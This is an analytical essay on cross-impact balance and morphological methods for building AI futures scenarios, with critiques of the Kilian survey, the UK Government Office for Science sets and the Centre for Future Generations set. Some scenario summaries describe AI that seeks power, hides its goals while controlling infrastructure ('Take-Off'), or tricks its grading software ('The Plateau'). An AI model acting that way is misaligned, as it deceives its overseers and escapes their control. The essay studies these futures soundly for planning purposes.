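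Weimer-Jehle defines the margin of a whole scenario as the lowest margin of any descriptor. By that measure, both scenarios have a margin of 0, because competition receives no scores and its two states always tie. Among the other descriptors, culture has the lowest margin, at 2. The margin helps analysts judge how much a result depends on uncertain scores. They may also accept scenarios whose inconsistency is small. If they allowed a shortfall of 2 in the invented box, ten configurations would pass, including the one in the table.

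CIB rejects the other 30 configurations because at least one part of each is under pressure to change. They could still occur, and CIB does not estimate how likely they are. Roponen and Salo consider such methods easy to use and well suited to exploration, but point out that the results cannot be used in a probabilistic risk analysis. Salo, Tosoni and colleagues (2022), in *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, object more strongly to cross-impact methods without probabilities. A risk assessment may overestimate the true risk but should not underestimate it. A CIB user who plans only for the two consistent scenarios cannot tell how much risk lies in the other 30.

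### Following the pressure to change

Succession shows where an inconsistent configuration leads. Under the usual rule, the analyst moves every inconsistent descriptor to its most favoured state, recalculates all the scores, and repeats this until nothing changes. From the configuration in the table, the steps are:

| Step | Competition | Work | Revenue | Politics | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
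| Start | Intense | Needed | Wage taxes | High | People |
| 1 | Intense | **Replaceable** | Wage taxes | High | People |
| 2 | Intense | Replaceable | **AI capital** | High | **AI** |
| 3 | Intense | Replaceable | AI capital | **Low** | AI |

Work changes first, from "needed" to "replaceable", because "replaceable" scores +1 and "needed" scores −1. Replaceable work then gives +3 to revenue from AI capital and +1 to AI-made culture, so revenue and culture change together. Low responsiveness now scores 2 + 1 = +3, so politics changes next. The less responsive government also raises the score of replaceable work to 2 + 1 = +3, and nothing changes after that.

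This sequence resembles the gradual story told by Kulveit and colleagues, but the resemblance is not evidence for the story, because the weights were set by assuming each of its links. Whether the steps represent time is a separate question.

Succession can also test whether a configuration that survived morphological analysis would last. One of the 24 survivors had intense competition, replaceable work and revenue from AI capital, but a responsive government and a culture made by people. It would not last with these weights. High responsiveness scores −2 + 1 = −1 and human culture scores −1, so both change in a single step.

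### Changing one score

Suppose another expert thinks that governments have much more power over automation, and raises the weight of politics on work from 1 to 3. All the other weights stay the same. In the configuration with intense competition and everything else in its first state, the scores for work become:

- needed: −2 + 3 = +1;
- replaceable: +2 − 3 = −1.

The margin for work changes from −2 to +2, and the configuration that set off the whole sequence is now a consistent scenario. There are four in total:

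| Competition | Work | Revenue | Politics | Culture | Score for chosen state of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrained | Needed | Wage taxes | High | People | 2 + 3 = +5 |
| Intense | Needed | Wage taxes | High | People | −2 + 3 = +1 |
| Restrained | Replaceable | AI capital | Low | AI | −2 + 3 = +1 |
| Intense | Replaceable | AI capital | Low | AI | 2 + 3 = +5 |

Competition determines everything else when politics has a weight of 1, but not when it has a weight of 3. With a weight of 1, if an international agreement restrained competition even after work, revenue, politics and culture had moved to their second states, succession would return all four to their first states. With a weight of 3, an agreement at that stage would bring none of them back, because an unresponsive government and replaceable work support each other through revenue and culture. A responsive government, however,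 could withstand intense competition. The first expert would therefore advise a government to concentrate on competition. The second would advise it to protect political responsiveness before it is lost, and would consider an agreement on competition much less useful.

The result changes when the weight reaches 2. Competition and politics then cancel out whenever they pull in opposite directions, so the two states of work tie at 0. Because the rule accepts ties, there are already four consistent scenarios. A change of one point is the smallest an expert can make on this scale of seven whole numbers. Two experts could agree about every cause in the box, differ only on whether the government's influence on automation is weak or moderate, and get different sets of futures.

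The other four weights matter much less. Revenue and culture each receive scores only from work, so they follow work whether the weight is 1 or 3. Politics receives scores from revenue and culture, which agree with each other in every consistent scenario. As long as all six weights stay positive, the consistent scenarios depend only on whether competition outweighs politics in its effect on work. Debating how strongly work influences tax revenue, for example, would not change the list. A workshop would do better to first test which scores affect the list, and then discuss those.

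### Cycles and attractor weights

Succession always ends in either a consistent scenario or a cycle of configurations that repeats forever, because the number of configurations is finite. Weimer-Jehle calls both *attractors*. Every matrix has at least one attractor, but some have no consistent scenario. Suppose powerful AI firms provoke strict regulation, strict regulation weakens the firms, weak firms lead the government to relax its rules, and lax rules make the firms powerful again. None of the four combinations of firms and rules is consistent, and succession passes through all of them in turn. A society could go through this cycle for a long time, but the cycle would not appear in a list of consistent scenarios.

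The *weight* of an attractor is the number of starting configurations that lead to it, including its own members. With the original scores, each of the two consistent scenarios in the invented box has a weight of 16, and there are no cycles. With politics at 3, 24 of the 32 starting configurations end in cycles, and each of the four consistent scenarios has a weight of only 2. One of these cycles starts from restrained competition and replaceable work, with everything else in its first state. In the first step, work returns to "needed" while revenue and culture react to the old state of work and move to AI. In the second, revenue and culture return while politics reacts and becomes unresponsive. In the third, politics recovers while work becomes replaceable, which restores the starting configuration.

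These cycles come from moving all the inconsistent descriptors at once. Weimer-Jehle describes three other rules:

- incremental succession, which lets a descriptor move only to a neighbouring state;
- local succession, which moves only the descriptor with the largest inconsistency;
- adiabatic succession, which moves only the first inconsistent descriptor in a list that runs from the fastest to the slowest.

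If the analyst applies the adiabatic rule to the descriptors in the order shown in the box, all the cycles disappear and each consistent scenario has a weight of 8. The four rules always give the same consistent scenarios, but they can give different cycles and weights. A weight should not be read as a probability, because it depends on the rule and counts every starting configuration equally, although some may be far more realistic than others.

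### Which changes leave the results alone?

Weimer-Jehle proves that four kinds of change to a matrix do not affect its consistent scenarios, succession paths, cycles or attractor weights. The proofs are short because each change leaves the impact scores unchanged, adds the same amount to all of a descriptor's scores, or multiplies them all by the same positive factor.

Adding the same number to all the scores that a single state gives to another descriptor doesn't change the results. Intense competition gives −2 to "needed" work and +2 to "replaceable" work. An expert who wrote 0 and +4 would get the same results, because only the difference between the scores matters. Weimer-Jehle recommends scores that add up to zero, as in the invented matrix, because they show that support for one state is also pressure against its rivals.

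Another is to multiply every score that a descriptor receives by the same positive number. If competition influenced work with a weight of 4 and politics influenced it with a weight of 2, work would still follow competition. The third is to multiply the whole matrix by a positive number, so a group can double all its scores, moving from a scale up to 3 to one up to 6, without changing the result.

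The last is a transfer between sources. Suppose the group adds 1 to the score from each state of competition to "needed" work, and subtracts 1 from the score from each state of politics to it. The score from intense competition rises from −2 to −1 and the score from a responsive government falls from +1 to 0, so the total is still −1. The two changes always cancel because every configuration contains exactly one state of competition and one of politics.

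None of this helps if the group's members use the scale unevenly. *Beyond Consistent Scenarios* (Ross, Gershenzon and Kleefeld, 2026) points out that the scores only rank influences by strength, but CIB adds them as if the steps between them were equal. Suppose one strong influence (3) favours a state and two weak ones (1 each) oppose it. The state wins by 3 to 2. If a weak influence is really two thirds as strong as a strong one, the scores should be 3 and 2, and the state loses by 3 to 4. The ranking of the influences is the same in both cases. In the invented box, this would not change the list of consistent scenarios, because only two influences act on the work descriptor and their ranking is enough to decide between them. In a box with ten or fifteen descriptors, many influences can act on one descriptor, and the spacing of the scale could matter a good deal. Ross and colleagues conclude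 that consistent scenarios express a particular panel's collective judgement and are not equilibria measured from data.

### The effect of symmetrical scores

The two consistent scenarios in the invented box are mirror images because of how the influences are scored. Weimer-Jehle proves that if reversing the order of the states leaves every block of scores unchanged, the mirror image of any consistent scenario is also consistent. If at least one descriptor also has an even number of states, the number of consistent scenarios must be even. A group that scores every influence symmetrically will therefore find a bad consistent scenario for each good one, regardless of what it believes about AI.

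Real influences are often one-sided. In Weimer-Jehle's teaching example of five people who influence one another's opinions, Helen's view affects Nancy's only when Helen agrees with a statement. The influence of work on government revenue is probably one-sided too. A government can't fund itself from wage taxes without wages, but even if most people earn wages, it could still get most of its revenue from AI firms if their profits were large enough.

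To record this, keep politics on work at its original weight of 1, and change the scores that "needed" work gives to revenue from +3 and −3 to zero. "Replaceable" work keeps its scores. There are now three consistent scenarios, the two original ones and this:

| Descriptor | State | Score | Rival's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Restrained | 0 | 0 |
| Work | Needed | +2 − 1 = +1 | −2 + 1 = −1 |
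| Revenue | AI capital | 0 | 0 |
| Politics | Low | +2 − 1 = +1 | −2 + 1 = −1 |
| Culture | People | +1 | −1 |

This future is the rentier state without mass unemployment. The government lives on AI profits and has stopped responding to its citizens, but people still have jobs and make their own culture, and nothing like a race is under way. The symmetrical scores had ruled this future out because they treated human work as a strong obstacle to revenue from AI capital. Cross-consistency assessment had kept it because human work and revenue from AI capital can coexist.

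Because the scores for revenue are tied, they show that nothing in the box would push the state away from relying on AI capital for revenue, but not how that reliance began. To explain how it began, the group would need to add another influence on revenue, such as the size of AI profits.

### Influences that depend on one another

CIB adds up influences, but ordinary scores can still rule out some conflicts that involve three states at once. The pair judgements failed to rule out an impossible budget that combined a generous income for everyone, little tax on AI firms and small wages. To exclude it, high taxes on AI firms and large wages could each give +2 to a generous income, while little tax and small wages each give −1, with opposite scores for a modest income. If only one source of money is available, the generous income scores 2 − 1 = +1. If neither is, it scores −2, and the configuration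 fails. However, these scores also favour a generous income whenever the government can afford one, unless a further descriptor, such as politics, favours a modest one.

An influence whose direction depends on a third factor is harder to represent in a cross-impact matrix. For example, AI-made culture might make governments more responsive when competition is restrained, because citizens use AI to inform themselves and organise, but less responsive when competition is intense, because rival firms and states use the same technology for propaganda. The matrix has only one fixed score for the influence of AI-made culture on each state of politics, whatever the level of competition. Adding a score for competition's direct influence on politics would not solve this, because that score would apply equally when people make the culture.

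Weimer-Jehle proves that this is not a limit in principle. By his universality theorem, any problem with a finite number of states has at least one CIB matrix that gives exactly the right consistent scenarios, cycles and succession paths. To prove this, he builds the logical operations NOT and AND out of scores. In the matrix for NOT, each state of one descriptor supports the opposite state of another. In the matrix for AND, two descriptors influence a third. Each "0" gives +2 to the outcome "0" and each "1" gives +1 to the outcome "1", so a single "0" makes the outcome "0". Combinations of NOT and AND can express any rule that leads from one configuration to the next.

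The drawback is that the matrix may need auxiliary descriptors and states. For the culture example, the group could add a descriptor with four states, one for each combination of competition and culture. Competition and culture each give +1 to the two states that match them, so the state that matches both always scores highest, with 2. The group can then enter whatever score it thinks appropriate for that state's effect on politics. The box grows from 32 configurations to 128, and the matrix from 80 entries to 160, although most of the new entries are zeros.

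Weimer-Jehle also describes a more direct solution, in which the group makes a separate matrix for each state of the descriptor that changes the influence. Here the group would make one matrix for restrained competition and another for intense competition, each giving the scenarios for its own case. This is easier to explain to a panel, but it requires a new set of scores each time the panel finds another such dependence. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable matrix exists, so someone on the panel still has to notice that the effect of AI-made culture depends on competition before anyone can include that dependence.

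## What have morphological studies of AI futures done?

Three teams have built AI scenario sets with morphological analysis and explained how they did it. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey combined a very large morphological box with a survey in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The UK Government Office for Science developed a set in 2023, published as *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), and replaced it in June 2026 with *AI Scenarios 2030*. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, built the set in *Advanced AI possible futures* between August 2024 and April 2025.

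Each box defined more configurations than anyone could write up:

| Scenario set | Configurations in the box | Left after screening | Written up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kilian and colleagues | 15,116,544 | No figure published | 4 |
| Government Office for Science, 2023 | 32 | 13 | 5 |
| Government Office for Science, 2026 | 64, at two extremes per descriptor | No new screening reported | 5 |
| Centre for Future Generations | 512 | 210, if one applies its published rules | 5, with two endings each |

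In the 2023 British set, screening cut the number of futures to roughly two fifths, and the selection that followed cut the remaining futures to roughly two fifths again. CFG's rules also leave about two fifths, but its team then used judgement to go from 210 configurations to about ten narratives. Kilian and colleagues do not report that screening removed any configurations.

### A very large box and a survey

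All three researchers in the Kilian study worked at the US National Intelligence University. Six of their 14 descriptors concern the technology: how capable AI becomes, how suddenly it improves, how widely it spreads, when it arrives, which research approach produces it and what speeds it up. Three describe the type of competition, the main class of risk and the main technical safety problem. The other five cover safety techniques, the kind of organisation that builds the first advanced system, its region, international governance and corporate governance.

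Four descriptors have four states and ten have three, so the box defines 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 configurations. The text gives a total of 47 states, but the table of results lists 46, which matches the descriptor counts (4 × 4 + 10 × 3).

Structural risk is one of the states in this box, an alternative to misuse and system failure under "dominant risk", although it should emerge from a combination of states. The invitation to the survey, *Scenario Mapping*, promised to highlight structural risks that receive less attention. But respondents could only score structural risk as a whole, and they gave it a lower average impact (0.58) than misuse (0.71) or failure (0.68).

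Kilian and colleagues asked people to rate each state in the box by itself, for its likelihood and for its impact on society and security. A full cross-consistency assessment would have required judgements on 981 pairs of states. They approached AI companies, universities, defence and intelligence analysts, and online forums on AI safety. They received 79 sets of answers on likelihood but only 42 on impact, which many experts found harder to judge. People with only basic knowledge gave widely scattered ratings, while more experienced respondents stayed closer to the average.

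Some participants worried that the descriptors overlapped and depended on one another. The team told them to judge each state independently, because it would evaluate the connections separately. All of the study's conclusions about combinations therefore come from calculations on ratings of single states.

### Why ratings of single states cannot show what fits together

The team first averaged the ratings for each pair. Two pairs from its published results illustrate the problem:

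| Pair of states | Likelihood ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| AI arms race and strong international governance | 0.67 and 0.43 | 0.55 |
| International cooperation and strong international governance | 0.37 and 0.43 | 0.40 |

By this measure, strong governance is more likely to accompany an arms race than to accompany cooperation. Yet the survey defined strong governance as multilateral agreements, verification and an international safety body, and an arms race as countries competing for dominance and militarising AI. The average does not reflect the tension between these two states because no respondent answered a question about them together. It would be 0.55 whether respondents thought the states always or never occurred together.

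The average also breaks the rule that a combination cannot be more likely than either of its parts. Strong governance alone scored 0.43, and adding an arms race raised the figure to 0.55. This happens with any two unequal ratings, since their average is always higher than the lower one. The ratings are also not probabilities, because exactly one of the three timelines for advanced AI must come true, yet their ratings (0.42, 0.66 and 0.43) add up to 1.51 instead of 1.

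Some ratings are hard to interpret even on their own. Respondents rated an "AI ecology", in which many interacting systems reach human and superhuman ability, as having less impact than AI that hardly improves (0.32 versus 0.41). They may have pictured a helpful ecology and a disappointing slump, or may have misread the labels.

The study describes a cross-consistency assessment, but its example of an inconsistent pair is a state paired with itself. Kilian and colleagues report that 1,120 pairs remained after they removed redundant and inconsistent ones. This can't be the number of compatible pairs of states, because the 46 states form only 981 pairs across different descriptors, or 1,035 if states of the same descriptor could also be paired.

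The team next calculated correlations between the ratings. A high correlation is evidence about the respondents. It means that people who rated one state higher also tended to rate the other higher, perhaps because those who worried about one also worried about the other. Even two states that exclude each other, such as "fast" and "slow" progress, can correlate just because some people give higher scores throughout than others do.

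Kilian and colleagues linked strongly correlated states in a network and used an algorithm to find communities, meaning groups with many links inside them. One of the two groups it found leaned towards sudden change and centralised control of AI, and the other towards slower change and wider distribution. But the slower group contained both moderate and strong international governance, and both a single country and a coalition of countries as the first developer. The options in each pair are alternatives by design, so states in the same group are not necessarily compatible.

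Negative correlations are no better as a test. Ratings for a "fast takeoff", in which AI goes from human level to far beyond it within days or less, had a strong negative correlation with ratings for advanced AI taking more than 40 years to arrive. People who expected advanced AI soon probably also tended to expect it suddenly. But a system that took 50 years to build could still improve itself that much in a week, so a group judging the pair would have no reason to exclude it.

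### From scores to four stories

The scenarios came from k-means clustering, which grouped pairs of states with similar average scores for impact and likelihood. The user chooses the number of groups. An arms race with strong governance averages 0.51 for impact and 0.55 for likelihood. AI that advances through real or simulated bodies, with hidden misaligned goals as the main technical risk, averages 0.52 and 0.56. The algorithm would treat these two pairs as very similar, although they have almost nothing to do with each other.

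The team asked for four groups, which ran from the lowest scores to the highest, and assigned states to the group in which they scored highest. It then wrote a story for each:

- *Balancing Act*: countries turn inward, AI improves little, and advanced AI is more than 40 years away.
- *Accelerating Change*: large technology companies gain power at the expense of states, and institutions cannot keep up. Advanced AI arrives in 20 to 40 years.
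- *Shadow Intelligent Networks*: intelligence emerges from a network of many weaker systems whose goals may be misaligned, also in 20 to 40 years.
- *Emergence*: during an arms race, a centralised project outside the West produces a fast takeoff within 20 years, and the AI seeks power.

Each story is coherent enough, but the sorting favours futures in which everything is mild or everything is severe. Fast takeoff had the highest impact rating in the survey (0.88) and strong international governance one of the lowest (0.15), so they are unlikely to appear in the same story. A policymaker might particularly want to see that combination, because it would show whether strong governance could cope with sudden change. Some mixing did occur in *Accelerating Change*, which includes fairly good governance despite a difficult geopolitical situation. Kilian and colleagues point out that similar scenarios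 rarely combine the two.

The researchers acknowledged the limits of expert judgement, including the poor record of past AI predictions, and did not present the stories as forecasts. The study is most useful as a list of descriptors and a record of what informed people expected in 2022.

Kilian and colleagues' preprint appeared in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the journal *Futures* published the work in August 2023. Respondents thought that AI able to do most human cognitive tasks would probably take 20 to 40 years, and they rated under 20 years about as likely as over 40. In three of the five futures that the Government Office for Science published in June 2026, AI matches or exceeds the average person at most cognitive tasks by 2030. In one of them, it outperforms experts at virtually all of these tasks from 2029. The Office assigns no likelihoods to its futures,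 but it now asks civil servants to test their policies against outcomes that most of the 2022 respondents placed decades away.

The 2022 box included a "low" capability state, in which AI would stay roughly as capable as it was then. That state is now impossible, which makes a quarter of the box's configurations (nearly 3.8 million) obsolete, along with the premise of *Balancing Act*.

### Five uncertainties and a vote

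The Government Office for Science worked much faster and used a far smaller morphological box because it wanted its scenarios ready for the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Its staff consulted more than 70 experts for the scenarios and a companion paper on risk. The staff listed 27 narrow uncertainties and grouped them into five descriptors: the capability of AI, access to it, its safety, its use and global cooperation.

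Each descriptor had two extreme states. For access, these were systems controlled mainly by big technology companies and widely available open-source systems. The Office called this an "unrealistically binary simplification" that it needed to keep the number of scenarios manageable.

The simplification also tied together factors that can vary separately. The "higher use" state combined AI that is part of everyday life with a government that consults the public and with favourable public opinion. The "lower use" state reversed all three. The box therefore excluded heavy use of AI by an angry public, although that is easy to imagine. The writers had to bring this combination back in the story of one finished scenario, *AI Disrupts the Workforce*, which comes close to it with businesses that automate and prosper while the public turns against them.

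This box had 32 configurations and 40 pairs of states, the same as the invented one. The Office tested each extreme against every other and removed the configurations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted to help pick the five most diverse and interesting. Neither the excluded pairs nor the 13 remaining configurations are listed in the published account, so a reader cannot tell whether a missing future was removed in the first step or passed over when the five were picked.

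After the vote, the Office replaced the two extremes with scores from 1 to 5:

| Descriptor, 2023 | AI Disappoints | AI "Wild West" | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Unpredictable Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Access | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Safety | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

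This made the stories more realistic but weakened their connection to the screening. Five descriptors with five levels each define 5⁵ = 3,125 configurations, and the Office had judged only the 32 in which every descriptor is at an extreme. The "Wild West" scenario has moderate capability and moderate use, so it is not one of those 32.

No scenario scores above 3 for global cooperation, even though half of the original 32 configurations had the cooperative extreme. Those configurations may have failed the screening or lost the vote, or the writers may have lowered their scores afterwards. The Office still lists stronger international collaboration among its findings, arguing that the challenges in the scenarios are harder to manage without global action. That may well be true, but the set has no highly cooperative future to compare with the others.

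The Office explained why it left out benign futures. The scenarios were for testing new policies, so they could not already include new action by the British government, and most of the experts thought a good outcome would require such action. An easy future is also a poor test of a policy. But leaving out benign futures makes the scenarios less useful for studying structural risk. The gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe could begin in a prosperous country with safe AI, and officials have little chance to look for problems there if none of the scenarios is favourable.

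### The British update of 2026

For the new set, the Government Office for Science kept most of its framework but made job losses a separate descriptor, so that it no longer treated the spread of AI and its effect on employment as one question. The six descriptors are now capability, distribution and access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. "Security" covers both whether AI stays under control and how well society contains malicious use. The new scenarios have these scores:

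| Scenario, 2026 | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

(An annex gives *Slow Burn* a 2 for access instead of a 3.) The scores are relative to what the Office considers plausible by 2030, so they are not comparable with the 2023 scores. Even a capability score of 1 means AI substantially better than that of 2026.

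Progress slows in both *Slow Burn* and *Open Frontier*. In *Open Frontier*, models that anyone can download nearly catch up with the best private ones, which spreads both the economic benefits and the means of attack. In *Augmented Growth* and *Transformation Economy*, AI can do most of a remote employee's work. In *Take-Off*, AI surpasses experts, and the leading system conceals its own goals and controls critical infrastructure.

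The Office says it used the same methodology as in 2023. It describes new evidence, expert workshops and peer review, but reports no new count of configurations, no excluded pairs, no shortlist and no vote. Two extremes for each of six descriptors would give 64 configurations, and the Office does not say whether anyone went through them. Four of the five scenarios are closely based on the old ones. The fifth, *Augmented Growth*, is new. It scores 5 for cooperation and so fills the gap in the earlier set, but the Office added it by editorial judgement, to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities.

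AI is equally capable in *Augmented Growth* and *Transformation Economy*. In *Augmented Growth*, people stay involved in most tasks and unemployment stays stable. In *Transformation Economy*, firms replace workers on a large scale, wage-tax revenue falls, and managers overrule AI less and less. Capability alone therefore does not determine what happens to society. But the two futures also differ in access, security, adoption and cooperation, so a reader cannot tell which of these differences protects jobs. The Office could have shown this with an intermediate configuration that changed only one descriptor, for example *Augmented Growth* with access as concentrated as in *Transformation Economy*.

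The new set also links capability closely to adoption. In every future where capability scores at least 3, adoption scores at least 4. The Office acknowledges that AI could be very capable but little used if laws, culture or costs held adoption back, and that fewer people might then lose their jobs. None of the five futures includes this combination.

An annex describes how the descriptors affect one another. Secure systems, for instance, are likely to receive more autonomy and so to displace more workers. Highly capable AI could set off an arms race, or it could push countries to cooperate. These are directed influences of the kind that CIB records, but the Office did not score them or check its scenarios against them. According to the annex, insecure AI should discourage adoption, but the *Take-Off* scenario combines the lowest security with high adoption. In the story, this happens because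 the leading system hides its intentions and the pressure of the race leads people to dismiss warnings.

After publication, the Department of Health and Social Care narrowed the set of scenarios further. It used only *Augmented Growth*, *Transformation Economy* and *Take-Off* in its own planning, because it assumed high AI capability and wanted to know how the health system would deploy AI. That assumption may be sensible, but it excluded both of the slower futures.

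### Nine yes-or-no questions

The Centre for Future Generations published the most detailed exclusion rules of the three, so its choices are the easiest to check. Its team says that it began with 25 parameters that could affect major decisions about AI, though its lists contain 22. It kept nine as descriptors, each with the states "yes" and "no":

- AI agents can do routine office work reliably.
- AI can make AI research at least three times faster.
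- Guardrails prevent large-scale misuse.
- A known method keeps AI to its developers' goals even when people can no longer check its work ("scalable alignment").
- The United States has only a narrow lead over China.
- One developer is a clear front-runner.
- Powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download, are available.
- The United States and China are in an escalating AI race.
- A binding multilateral agreement restricts advanced AI.

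Nine descriptors with two states each give 2⁹ = 512 configurations.

The team chose the nine descriptors with a filter it called "causal independence". It wanted them to come from the middle of the causal chain and to be as independent of one another as possible, so that each would add its own variation. It dropped public backlash as too far upstream, and job losses and rapid uptake of AI as too far downstream. The textbook procedure for two-by-two grids is also meant to avoid dependence between factors.

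The nine are still not independent. The team writes that an arms race could lead developers to cut corners on safety, and that large-scale misuse could affect the chances of a race or a treaty. The filter mainly removed intermediate steps. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), the full text of CFG's stories, includes a scenario called *Diplomacy*. In it, job losses and near-accidents alarm the public, and public pressure helps bring about international coordination. The box contains AI's abilities at the start of this chain and the treaty at the end, but the writers had to add the public's role in between.

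### Four rules and 210 configurations

To reduce the 512 configurations, the team examined pairs and triples of states and published four exclusions:

| Excluded combination, as coded | Reason given | Configurations containing it |
|---|---|---|
| No automated AI research, no scalable alignment | Alignment matters less if AI stays less capable | 128 |
| Clear front-runner, narrow US lead, no multilateral agreement | Assumed impossible without coordination | 64 |
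| Powerful open-weight models, inadequate guardrails | Less relevant to policy | 128 |
| US–China race, no automated AI research | Unrealistic | 128 |

The exclusions overlap, so their numbers cannot simply be added up. The survivors are easier to count by groups of descriptors that share a rule:

- Office agents appear in no rule and can take either of 2 states.
- Automated research, alignment and the US–China race have 8 combinations, of which 5 survive.
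- The front-runner, the US lead and the agreement have 8, of which 7 survive.
- Open-weight models and guardrails have 4, of which 3 survive.

Applying the team's rules mechanically leaves 2 × 5 × 7 × 3 = 210 configurations, a figure the team did not publish.

Only two of the rules, those on the front-runner and the US–China race, concern what could happen. Applied alone, they would leave 336 configurations. The other two rules remove 126 more because the team considered them less important. Ritchey's three grounds for exclusion do not include irrelevance. Importance is a reasonable basis for choosing which futures to write about, but a reader who sees only the reduced set may assume that the futures removed on this basis are impossible.

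The rule on automated research and alignment removes a quarter of the box, including every configuration in which, as in early 2025, AI does not yet make research three times faster and nobody has a method of scalable alignment. Two of the finished scenarios seem to break the rule. In *The Plateau*, AI struggles with long tasks and learns to trick the software that grades it. In *Big AI*, it speeds up research by only 50%, and Özcan and colleagues mention no solution to alignment. The team may have meant only that alignment makes little difference when AI is weaker, in which case it could have merged the two alignment states instead of deleting one.

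The team's explanation of its open-weight rule doesn't match the code. The team writes that it excluded futures with powerful open-weight models but no large-scale misuse, because misuse is more relevant to policy. But the code excludes futures where open-weight models have inadequate guardrails, which is where misuse is most likely. Either version leaves 210 configurations, but 70 of them differ. The finished stories appear to follow the explanation, since *Decentralised Mayhem* describes a wave of cyberattacks after a group breaks the safeguards on an open-weight model.

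The rule on the front-runner has a similar mismatch. It excludes futures that combine a narrow US lead with a clear front-runner, meaning a company at least a year ahead of every competitor. The team's table defines a narrow US lead as less than a year over China. The exclusion therefore makes sense for American companies, since none could be a clear front-runner while the lead was narrow. But the explanation of the rule describes the same state as a US lead of *at least* a year. With that definition, the rule would exclude an American company that is well ahead of everyone, which is possible. The table's definition is also a problem if the front-runner is Chinese. The United States would then be behind, which counts as less than a year ahead, so the rule would remove that future too unless there were a multilateral agreement.

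The rule on the US–China race is a judgement about how governments behave. The team argued that AI would not become urgent enough for national security until it could greatly accelerate its own development. But a government might start a programme costing tens of billions of dollars because it *expects* automated research and fears coming second. Without this rule, 252 configurations would remain instead of 210.

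### From 210 configurations to five scenarios

The team then stopped looking at single states and grouped the remaining configurations into broad narratives. It asked which futures were "must-have" and whether changing one more state would alter the lesson for policymakers. If not, it folded that variation into another scenario. The team says it had no fixed number in mind, but it expected about ten scenarios and later treated ten as the maximum. It acknowledges that some finer variations were lost. This step cut the number of futures by a factor of about 21, far more than the four rules did, but the team published no rule for it that another group could apply.

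News and conversations with experts changed the stories again, apparently for the better. The team had assumed that an AI arms race would end in acute conflict, but reviewers suggested that countries might settle into a long, tense rivalry, so it wrote both endings, *Hot War* and *Multipolar World*. It also added an ending to its *Take-off* scenario after Chinese companies released competitive open-weight models.

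The ten initial narratives became five scenarios with two endings each. The published method does not list the nine states for each scenario, so a reader cannot place the scenarios in the morphological box or look up their neighbours. In *The future of AI*, the Centre for Future Generations' public summary, the team says it chose the scenarios partly to provoke thought. It had also warned that its approach might not carry over to other studies.

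All three teams' sets include a future in which AI progress is slow and one in which AI improves abruptly and people risk losing control of it. This overlap is limited evidence that separate searches found the same important possibilities, because a descriptor for the speed or level of progress almost guarantees a slow future and a fast one, and the searches were not fully separate. Dexter Docherty advised the British team in 2023 and CFG, while Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Hamish Hobbs advised CFG and the British team of 2026. CFG also consulted Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, and used the computing projections from their *AI 2027* as an upper limit for its own.

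## What has cross-impact balance shown about whole societies?

The annex to the 2026 British scenarios describes how the descriptors affect one another but gives no scores. The Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre, has scored such influences for the whole world. In its Polycrisis Core Model, the institute uses CIB to look for combinations of states of 11 global systems that could be stable around 2040. A "polycrisis" is a set of crises that worsen one another, such as the recent overlap of the COVID pandemic, extreme weather, food price shocks and war.

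Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues set out version 2.5 of their model in *Polycrisis Core Model* (August 2025). Thomas Homer-Dixon, who leads the team, has since presented a new version in *Polycrisis Core Model, v3.0* (April 2026) and further results in *Pathways to the Hope Attractor* (August 2026).

### Eleven systems and 1,832 scores

| Descriptor | States |
|---|---|
| Economy | Laissez-faire growth; guided growth; low growth; managed contraction; unmanaged failure |
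| Type of government | Strong democracy; illiberal democracy; strong autocracy; weak autocracy; "nonocracy" (no working central state) |
| World order | Fragmentation; multipolarity; consolidated blocs; multilateral rules; thick global governance |
| Conflict | Low violence; widespread non-state violence; civil or proxy war; international war; great-power war |
| Inequality | Four combinations of high or low inequality between and within countries |
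| Energy | Fossil-fuel dependence; peak oil and gas; green-tech breakthrough; low-carbon contraction |
| Food | Present industrial system; agri-tech breakthrough; agro-ecological; variable by region; failed industrial system |
| Warming by 2100 | Below 2.5 °C; 2.5 to 4 °C; above 4 °C |
| Burden of disease | Low; medium; high |
| Transport | Fragmented and failing; fit for now; fit for the future |
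| Information technology | A rollout that is limited, managed or unmanaged |

Five descriptors have five states, two have four and four have three, so the box defines 5⁵ × 4² × 3⁴ = 4,050,000 configurations. Each of its 916 pairs of states needs a score in both directions, which makes 1,832 scores. The team based these scores on data, scientific studies and expert knowledge, after 18 months of preliminary work. For example, it gave +3 to the influence of nonocracy on the fragmentation of the world order.

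The 1,832 scores that Homer-Dixon presents as empirically grounded causal judgements cover every cell in the matrix, including the zeros. The team sometimes entered a zero because it could not judge the influence.

### Confidence in place of strength

A CIB score normally records how strong an influence is, but in the Polycrisis Core Model it records how confident the team is that the influence exists. Suppose the team were certain that better public health helps democracy a little, and only mildly confident that mass surveillance would destroy it. The scores would be +3 and −1, for a net of +2 in democracy's favor.

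A zero can mean no influence, opposing influences that cancel out, or too much uncertainty for the team to judge. When the scores are added up, a very uncertain influence counts the same as none. This is a problem for new technology, whose political effects are hard to document in advance. A team that scored AI this way might find that AI hardly affects politics only because it had entered zeros for the effects it was unsure about.

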